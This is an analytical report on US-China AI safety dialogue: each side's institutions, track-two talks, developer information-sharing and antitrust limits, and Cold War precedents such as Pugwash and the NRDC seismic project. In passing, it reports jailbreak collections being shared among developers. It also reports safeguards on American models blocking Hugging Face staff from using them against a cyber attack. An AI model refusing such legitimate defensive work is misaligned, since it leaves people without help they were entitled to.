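China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration, which clears generative AI services, mainly regulates online content and data. CAISI's supposed counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing itself, although several members do. One member with testing expertise, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. If the two delegations wanted a common test for a risk such as help with biological weapons, CAISI might be able to design its half, but it would not be clear whom to contact in Beijing, or whether that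 person could get a ministry to act on a bad result.

Many Chinese experts would reject the suggestion that both countries are equally unprepared. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, they think China already has a fairly complete multi-agency system, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They have a point about the law, since China could add tests for extreme risks to a clearance system that companies already have to use, whereas Washington would first need to make its own system compulsory. But rules on content and data do not provide an agency that can judge whether a model is dangerous, so the Asia Society's criticism still holds on that point.

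This argument counts against official talks more than unofficial ones. If neither government can yet carry out a technical agreement, official talks can't yet deliver one either. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. It also names China's unofficial AI safety experts as the most likely source of the working-level knowledge and trust that an official channel will need, and it faults American officials, including those at CAISI, for not engaging seriously with them. A mixed dialogue can also bring together agencies of the same government. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts's review, recalls that the Beijing nuclear rounds grew from fewer than 30 people to more than 80. The Chinese team came to include several branches of the military, the foreign and commerce ministries, and weapons scientists. Such meetings can show where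 agencies disagree, but they can't give any agency authority over the others.

### Whether the two sides are equally free

American academics at these meetings usually speak only for themselves. Their Chinese counterparts may work for institutes that answer to a ministry, the army or the party, and they risk more by straying from the official position. If so, the Chinese side hears a real debate among Americans and responds with a prepared statement. The nuclear dialogue partly supports this worry. Its Chinese hosts were think tanks affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the foreign ministry, and in the early meetings their participants arrived with what Santoro and Gromoll call "stilted, pre-cooked talking points".

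This changed slowly. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years to build enough confidence for franker conversation. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans watched them argue over whether China should keep its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. An AI dialogue in its second year may still be at the talking-points stage, and its organisers shouldn't assume it will stay there.

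The Americans were also less independent than the argument implies. The Pentagon paid for the dialogue, and its conveners consulted the Defense and State departments beforehand about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to send. Chinese participants could reasonably have wondered to what extent the Americans were giving their own views.

In the nuclear dialogues, the Chinese experts' closeness to the state let them deliver advice but didn't get it accepted. They seem to have been unanimous in advising their leaders to accept official talks, but the party refused. One of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". In AI it will also matter which part of the state a participant is close to. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua, but even if they convince the ministry of an idea, it may still need the support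 of security and planning agencies that the ministry can't command.

The American participants were more independent but did no better at influencing their government's policy. According to Roberts, US policy did not adapt to what the meetings revealed about Chinese thinking. For example, the Chinese participants had explained why American assurances about missile defence did not reassure them, but the US government kept giving much the same assurances. Leaders' willingness to listen seems to have mattered more than the participants' independence.

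### What the talks may cost

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks that Beijing sees AI safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he cites China's complaints about export controls at the 2024 Geneva talks. Those complaints are good evidence of what Beijing wanted but poor evidence that it was gathering intelligence, because openly asking for chips does not involve stealing anything.

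In the nuclear talks, China received much more information than it gave. Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what China received was already public, and that what the Americans learned was rarer and more significant because China publishes so little. Santoro co-organised the dialogue and would be expected to defend it, and some other American experts thought that China gained more, including the ability to criticise US policy more effectively. The defence is also harder to apply to AI, because governments publish reviews of their nuclear policy, while a developer may have good commercial and security reasons to keep a testing method to itself.

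Some Americans want the talks partly for what they can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going and understand China's vulnerabilities, which she spoke of exploiting (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a candid argument for dialogue, but it also gives Chinese security officials a strong reason to keep their best engineers out of the talks.

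A subtler problem is that unofficial talks are especially prone to sending mixed signals. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue kept asking the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could still strike back after a nuclear attack by the other. Senior American participants readily called this an "objective fact" but explained that no president could say so publicly. The Chinese participants continued to expect a formal pledge, which had not come by the time the dialogue ended. Official negotiators working from an agreed text might have sounded colder but misled the Chinese less.

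The last objection is that talks can look like progress when there is none. Kimmel, who favours dialogue, concedes to the hawks that both governments may want to "talk but do nothing", because talks add a line to a summit statement, make a country look responsible or delay binding rules. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) would judge a summit by what China carries out rather than by how many new agreements it produces. Harding also doubts that AI guardrails will constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them. R Street notes that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history while other countries complied.

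These critics are writing about official diplomacy, where false reassurance is a greater danger than in unofficial talks because a text with two presidents' names on it reassures more people than a think tank's readout. Their arguments offer little support for the view that official talks deliver. R Street wants conversation but no binding limits on AI, which only governments can provide. McGuire accepts a narrow official dialogue but expects tighter export controls, rather than talks, to change Beijing's mind.

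Unofficial talks can also mislead their own participants, though less obviously. Roberts writes that by 2009 the nuclear group had compiled a substantial catalogue of each country's misperceptions of the other, but found that leaders seemed to have no interest in correcting them. The meetings continued for another ten years, and Roberts still considers them a success because of what both sides learned. Wheeler took a similar view in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), written while the meetings were still going on, and thought they were worth continuing as long as nobody expected too much.

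### Where the two views part

Few people on either side dispute that governments must make the agreements, or that they will need outside experts to make good ones. But those who run unofficial dialogues think busy officials lack well-developed ideas. Their critics think officials lack permission from their leaders and governments lack agencies able to act, so another unofficial dialogue would add little. The nuclear record favours the critics, because experts from both countries came to want official talks and still did not get them. AI may turn out differently now that both presidents have given permission.

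They also disagree about what to do when the other government refuses to meet officially. At the 2020 review, Chinese participants argued against rejecting a good option because it wasn't the best one, and thought that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had deprived both countries of a useful dialogue. American officials had concluded that continuing the unofficial talks anyway gave Beijing no reason to change. Both positions are defensible, but the American one works only if the other government minds losing the unofficial talks, and China apparently did not mind enough.

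How much authority matters depends on what the official talks are for. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event as Chan, thought that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding either country. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now and suggested standards and guidelines instead, China Daily reported. An unofficial group could draft most of those, but it could not supply the approval from Beijing that Chan was asking for. Without that approval, some of the Chinese engineers best able to help might never be allowed to join.

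## The case for direct technical exchange between developers and testers

Some advocates of dialogue want the people who build and test AI models to talk to each other, with officials either in the room or informed afterwards. They care more about whether participants understand the technology than whether they can sign an agreement. A developer holds the model, its usage logs and the results of its pre-release tests, and governments see much of this only when the company chooses to show them. A brief from the industry's Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer may tell an agency about a new capability, or about early findings from red teaming, in an informal exchange on terms that suit both. Two governments that discussed testing without any developers would be relying largely on second-hand accounts.

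Outside testers depend more on developers for access to American models than to Chinese ones. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that Chinese companies release almost all their models openly. Outsiders can therefore download and test them. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August 2026 that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. But a downloaded model doesn't come with the company's training records or logs.

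### What supporters propose

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and corporate documents, 30 of them Chinese, to find subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views. It recommended that existing industry groups, such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on ways to trace where digital content comes from, either include Chinese companies or set up separate tracks with them. An Oxford policy paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, based on the same research, also called for companies to join governments in discussing standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, which includes red teaming.

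However, Siddiqui and colleagues would leave dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, to talks between governments, and would limit the standards discussions to ordinary product safety. Companies would therefore have the smallest role on the subjects where their private knowledge matters most. They also admit that common ground isn't necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. The American documents they used date from 2024 or earlier and rely heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded.

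MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, propose that the United States and China discuss dangerous capabilities through regular contact between technical specialists. The specialists would explain how they test for a short list of risks and what they do to reduce them. The list might include cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries would not trade concessions, and export controls, China's policy on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

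Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They think each country already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, and the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Three months later, James Lewis expressed a preference for standards and guidelines over arms control, which fits the same approach. Such an exchange needs no verification because nobody has promised anything. But it can't help with a precaution that either country would take only if the other took it too.

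Under this plan, specialists from government agencies, not companies, would accompany senior officials. This should prevent a repeat of the mismatch in Geneva, but companies would still hold the relevant information. American agencies test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so agency experts could explain a testing method to Chinese colleagues but might need a company's permission to discuss the results. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks both delegations need "lab-level expertise". Company engineers could supply it, but only as advisers to their governments.

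### What exists now

The Frontier Model Forum is the main place where American developers share safety information. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names representatives of the same six. In August 2026 its home page showed only the four founders, without Amazon and Meta, but didn't mention that any member had left. No Chinese company appears on any of these lists.

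The Forum's entry criteria don't mention nationality. A member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating their risks, and have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. Zhipu might be a plausible Chinese candidate, since Singer and Munga found it was the only Chinese frontier company to sign an international set of industry safety commitments.

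The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. All six companies are American, so an agreement with Chinese companies would probably take longer.

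The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these exchanges have made their models safer. It gives no figures, and the Forum is judging its own work. Still, the report is the best available sign that competitors can share sensitive material regularly. The Forum also planned a trial with frontier companies outside its membership, but did not say whether any would be Chinese.

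Contact between North American and Chinese experts has been much more limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held confidential talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI, citing the Financial Times. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed bodies, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. American engineers may have learned how Chinese scholars saw the risks, but not how the largest Chinese developers tested their products.

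In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report cited in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Concordia AI has hosted discussions that included Google DeepMind. Maxwell mentions no Chinese developer in the delegation and no exchange of test results. Concordia AI can explain what Chinese companies do, but it can't provide access to their logs.

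The conversation wasn't purely technical. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing development if the United States did the same. That is a fair question for people who build these systems to ask, but no engineer on either side can answer it. Their interest in it suggests that a meeting of technical experts won't stay on technical subjects just because its organisers want it to.

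### What companies can't easily share

That question is also the riskiest under American competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies over what they called an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to competitors agreeing to do so.

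Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action could deter useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. This fear may be exaggerated. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and the Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under antitrust safeguards. Comparing ways to test a model looks fairly safe legally, but discussing when to release it looks risky.

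Companies have little official guidance on which kinds of collaboration antitrust law allows. The government has withdrawn its 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and, in February 2026, asked for comments on a replacement, according to the Mercatus Center. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

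Export controls apply to technical information and access to models as well as to chips. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's more capable model, Mythos 5. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a month later the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese tester could not have evaluated Mythos 5 at that point even with Anthropic's consent. Anthropic was unlikely to consent anyway, as Amodei had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version.

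Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies deal with Chinese entities when developing standards. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a recognised standards body to a private workshop, although a workshop is the better place to admit that a test doesn't work.

Trade secrets are a problem even between friendly companies. Competitors can learn what a new model can do from pre-release test results, and anyone who obtains a collection of jailbreaks can use it to attack the model. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing a flaw only after they have fixed it, or by explaining a test method without its questions and answers, though some methods are safer to share than others. But confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has withheld a result for that reason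 or because it would help a competitor.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Before the May 2026 summit, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors, mainly in China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents the allegation as part of the domestic pressure for tighter chip controls, so Chinese engineers may take it as an excuse for restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Forum, have been sharing information to detect such copying, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). They are thus cooperating against some of the companies that an industry track would invite.

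The dispute also makes joint testing harder in practice, because people who evaluate a model and people who want to copy it both send it many carefully chosen questions and record the answers. A company could give testers separate accounts with usage limits, but it would need to trust them first.

The last obstacle is domestic politics. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Triolo's phrase "politically radioactive" for the idea of giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models, even for defence against cyber attacks. When news of Concordia AI's visit appeared in November 2026, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers were investigating that use. Neither effort was aimed at safety talks, but a company might still turn down a meeting with Chinese engineers rather than have to explain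 it to Congress.

### Whether companies would write rules to suit themselves

Critics of an industry-led exchange fear that developers would use talk of safety to obtain rules that favour them. In October 2026 the Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". The administration is not neutral, because President Trump opposes new guardrails on AI and has his own reasons to doubt the motives of companies that ask for them. But the concern is older than this dispute. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

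A standard can favour large companies even if the people who write it mean well. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for shared rules on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily provide the extensive testing and verification the two men favour. Clément Delangue, who heads the open-model company Hugging Face, told the same meeting that safeguards on American models had blocked his staff from using those models against a cyber attack. They used an open Chinese model instead. A group that included only companies selling closed models might never have heard of that problem.

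Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, without government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their motives may therefore be better than the critics suppose, but they would still run the body that regulates them.

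Chinese participation might make some kinds of steering harder. Companies that give their models away would resist a rule that only closed models could meet, and Beijing would support them. On other matters the two sides would agree, because no developer is keen on expensive tests or broad duties to report its own failures. Smaller developers and the public would have no representative there to object. The risk also depends on the subject. Engineers have little room to favour their employers when they compare ways to measure a model's hacking ability, but much more when they discuss what score should block a release.

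### Safeguards and their cost in candour

Independent testers could compare models from both countries without passing one company's secrets to another. The planned standards body would certify auditors, which helps only if the companies can't withdraw certification from auditors whose findings they dislike. Engineers are also less likely to mention a failure they don't yet understand if testers might publish it in a report that names their company, and those failures are often the ones other developers most need to hear about.

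Publishing the agenda gives up less confidentiality, since it reveals the subjects of a meeting but not what anyone said. Competition authorities could see that release dates and prices weren't on it, and smaller companies could complain about what was missing. A business review letter would have a similar effect, because companies have to describe their plan when they request one and the Justice Department normally makes the correspondence public. But participants tend to keep to a published agenda, so a problem discovered the previous week may have to wait for the next meeting. Hostile politicians can also use the agenda to decide what to ask about.

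Engineers would probably speak least candidly if an official chaired the meeting. Chinese engineers would be admitting failures in front of a state that can refuse to clear their products, and the Americans in front of one that had recently restricted a model by order. However, an official could stop a discussion that strayed from testing into release plans, and a Chinese official's presence would signal the approval from Beijing that Chan was asking for. Amodei also wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. It may still be better for officials to approve the agenda, open the meeting and receive a written account afterwards, while a competition lawyer stays in the room with the engineers.

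## What earlier dialogues changed in nuclear arms control and cyber security

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met privately, and their governments later signed treaties on the subjects they had discussed. This sequence, which defenders of unofficial AI dialogues often cite, proves little about the meetings' influence, because the governments were working on the same subjects themselves. To show that a dialogue had influence, a historian should look for a distinctive proposal that predates the government's own version, archives or memoirs that show officials receiving it, and a participant with access to the decision-makers. The hardest part is finding out what the government was already planning, and so what it might have done anyway.

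It is hard to show that a dialogue changed a government's position. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that both superpowers could keep a small number of missiles during the first stage of disarmament. Two years later, the newsletter of the Pugwash Conferences expressed "little doubt" that the conferences' discussions had inspired the offer (Pugwash (1964)). But the physicist Bernard Feld, who was active in Pugwash himself, had written in a letter reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter* (1962) that the offer sounded very much like the "minimum deterrent" that many Western supporters of arms control already favoured. Gromyko's staff could therefore have read about the idea in a magazine rather than learned of it through Pugwash.

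### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the test ban of 1963

Pugwash began in 1957 in the Canadian village it is named after. Its early participants were eminent scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. Some advised their governments, but they attended as individuals.

The governments were then arguing about a ban on nuclear tests, mainly about how to verify it. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow feared that they would spy. Officials knew about the problem independently of Pugwash. In the summer of 1958, according to the National Security Archive, an official Conference of Experts in Geneva studied the main ways to detect tests and agreed on a system of monitoring stations inside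 the countries concerned.

In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of sealed, unmanned seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". An international commission would collect the recordings, and the scientists hoped it would need to request very few inspections. Nikita Khrushchev raised the idea in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December, and Kennedy discussed the Pugwash proposal by name in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the two governments' negotiators exchanged lists of possible sites and measurements of the background noise at them in January 1963.

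The proposal for unmanned seismic stations can be traced from unofficial talks to formal negotiations more clearly than most such ideas, but its origin is uncertain. Khrushchev called it a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed, and pointed out that none of the American signatories represented the government or was a seismologist. The Federation of American Scientists noted that US negotiators had themselves suggested unmanned stations earlier, as a supplement to staffed ones. Pugwash may have revived an American idea in a form that the Soviet leaders liked.

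The black boxes did not settle the dispute. Khrushchev offered three stations, but all were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so Kennedy thought they would do little to explain suspicious tremors. In February a Soviet negotiator insisted on no more than two or three stations and two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. By then the United States had reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. In July Khrushchev accepted a narrower ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and also for the black boxes.

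*History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises a survey of the historical research in which people closely involved in the negotiations credit Pugwash directly. They may have meant years of contact rather than one proposal. Such influence is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders two months before they exchanged letters.

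The Dartmouth Conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, are less closely connected to the same treaty. They brought together prominent private citizens from the United States and the Soviet Union, including writers, scientists and business people, to discuss relations between the two countries in general. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned against nuclear tests, helped to found them. The conferences are not known for any test-ban proposal as specific as the black boxes, so the case for their influence on the treaty depends largely on Cousins.

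Cousins certainly contributed to the test ban treaty. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to visit Khrushchev in December 1962, and how Kennedy used the trip to send word that he wanted a test ban. When Cousins returned in April 1963, Khrushchev was furious because he had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, who then asked for more. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding". Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a major speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June and announced new talks in Moscow, which produced the treaty in 12 days. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, considers Cousins's role small but important and neglected.

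This is good evidence that a private messenger can be useful, but not that a dialogue can. Kennedy approved Cousins as the messenger and told him what to say. The conferences may have made Cousins familiar in Moscow, but Wittner explains the whole mission without mentioning them.

### Pugwash and missile defence

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, although the surviving documents provide less direct evidence. The treaty limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. American scientists had argued for such limits, saying that a country facing a missile defence would build more missiles to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. They also argued that defences would favour whichever side struck first in a crisis, because its defences would then have to stop only the other side's surviving missiles.

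Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), dates the crucial conversations to 1964 and names Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as two people who later helped persuade their government of the American scientists' view. In a 1983 open letter, described in von Hippel (2013), Soviet scientists similarly recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were futile and would provoke an arms race. This is useful evidence because people rarely volunteer that a rival changed their minds. But the Soviet scientists wrote the letter shortly after President Reagan announced a new missile-defence programme, and they were asking whether American scientists still held the old view, so they had a reason to be generous about the Americans'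 past influence.

The most thorough research is Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews and concludes that such networks at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) reviews that evidence step by step for potential funders of similar dialogues. The evidence is strongest that the Soviet scientists themselves changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans outside the main conferences. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had persuaded him.

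It is less certain that the scientists influenced Soviet leaders. Soviet participants had access to the leadership, and the leaders learned of a 1967 disagreement within the delegation, in which a scientist argued for limits and a military official argued against them. But there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. It is also unclear whether their advice was necessary. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, American officials were making the same argument about missile defence, and Soviet advisers may already have decided that the technology would not work. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders would have accepted the limits solely because of doubts about the technology.

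That estimate seems fair, though it may slightly understate what the scientists added. A Soviet leader who heard the argument from an American negotiator could suspect a trick to keep his country undefended, but he had less reason to suspect Artsimovich. The Americans brought the argument to Pugwash and used the meetings to find people who could make it credibly in Moscow.

Other historians are more cautious. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically examined before, found that Pugwash was historically significant as a forum for communication but had clear limits. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, writes that the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure make Pugwash hard to research.

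### The seismic monitoring project of 1986

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences not only discussed verification but also built three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan, and began collecting data.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that a private American centre had already proposed a moratorium to Moscow in January 1985, after the State Department rejected the idea because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Reagan administration still refused to join after Gorbachev's invitation, still citing verification.

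In September 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who knew Gorbachev personally, suggested to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group monitor its nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev with a similar idea in early 1986. The Soviet foreign ministry found it unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists then suggested approaching the Academy instead, and an Academy delegation that visited Virginia in March liked the plan.

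Von Hippel noticed the difference between the two routes in Moscow that April. A delegation he accompanied exchanged polite statements with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and left. In a separate meeting, Velikhov first asked, "Do you have any good ideas?", and they ended with a plan for a workshop the following month. The workshop considered three monitoring proposals. Two would have needed the American government to take part, so the NRDC's private version was chosen, with technical design and a scientific director taken from the others.

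The two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May 1986. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that the NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in just over a week. Seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, and their Soviet colleagues opened the first station on 9 July, and all three stations were running by the end of August. The initial equipment was portable and mostly on loan. The teams later installed better instruments, some in boreholes up to 100 metres deep to escape surface noise.

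Kremlin documents show how the project got permission. Velikhov lobbied hard, and the military strongly opposed him, according to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*. The CPSU Central Committee formally approved the project in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), on the day the first station opened. The resolution cites a memo from six senior figures, including Shevardnadze, whose ministry had earlier refused, and orders the party's propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. The leadership plainly saw the stations as a way to put pressure on Washington as well as a scientific experiment. To satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed.

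The science addressed a real dispute. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the strength of the seismic signal, q is the explosion's yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from earlier tests. The bias correction is needed because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the cooler rock under Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an American one of equal size. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.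 For Soviet tests, American analysts had adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, which made tests near the limit look like violations.

Stations in Kazakhstan could help correct this. A seismic wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the opposite direction. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so measuring the signals from those tests near the Soviet site would show how much the rock weakened them. Cochran reported in April 1987 that a preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance. The recordings were also relevant to a complete test ban. According to an earlier study, 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a limit of one kiloton, and the first data fitted the study's assumptions about background noise and high-frequency waves.

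Both governments then obstructed the monitoring. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and before each test a military official flew in to seal the instruments. Getting the team back to restart them took so long that the stations were down about half the time over the next two months. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the aim was to detect secret tests, and the NRDC now received advance notice of tests that Moscow had never previously announced. His view is reasonable for a demonstration, but the arrangement would be useless for verification, since a government planning a secret test could switch off the equipment first.

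The American government obstructed the other half of the project. In July 1986 Cochran expected Soviet scientists in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Washington would not let them visit the proposed sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way of measuring yields. In CORRTEX, the spreading shock wave crushes a cable placed in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The method needs preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect a secret test. Moscow would not let the seismologists attend. They got seven-day visas and stayed in California, where they chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

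The project's clearest result was more monitoring. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, in effect continuing the NRDC's work. The White House rejected the plan, while one of its witnesses complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. IRIS, a consortium of American universities, saw that Moscow now allowed foreign stations, and in April 1988 it began a joint programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations operating in the former Soviet Union and seven under construction.

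Von Hippel thinks the project had a bigger political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory before the two countries concluded their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That is harder to establish, because the Soviet government had already agreed in 1979 to an American seismic station in the city of Obninsk, and Washington backed out after the invasion of Afghanistan. Gorbachev had also said in 1985 that verification would be no obstacle to a test ban, so the private scientists did not have to convert him. They gave him a quick way to act on the offer when the American government would not take it up.

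They did not change Reagan's mind either. The two governments announced formal negotiations on testing in September 1987, and in 1990 the US Senate approved the 1974 treaty and a companion agreement with new verification rules, but testing continued. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration wanted to keep testing for its own reasons and used verification as an excuse. Paine worked for the NRDC, Cochran ran the project and von Hippel helped to arrange it, so their judgements of its importance deserve some caution. The Kremlin's papers and the stations themselves are evidence that does not rely on their accounts.

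Even Velikhov could not always overcome the Soviet military's objections. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to a secret laser site at Sary Shagan to disprove Pentagon claims about it. The Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov took American scientists there in July 1989, when the political climate had changed.

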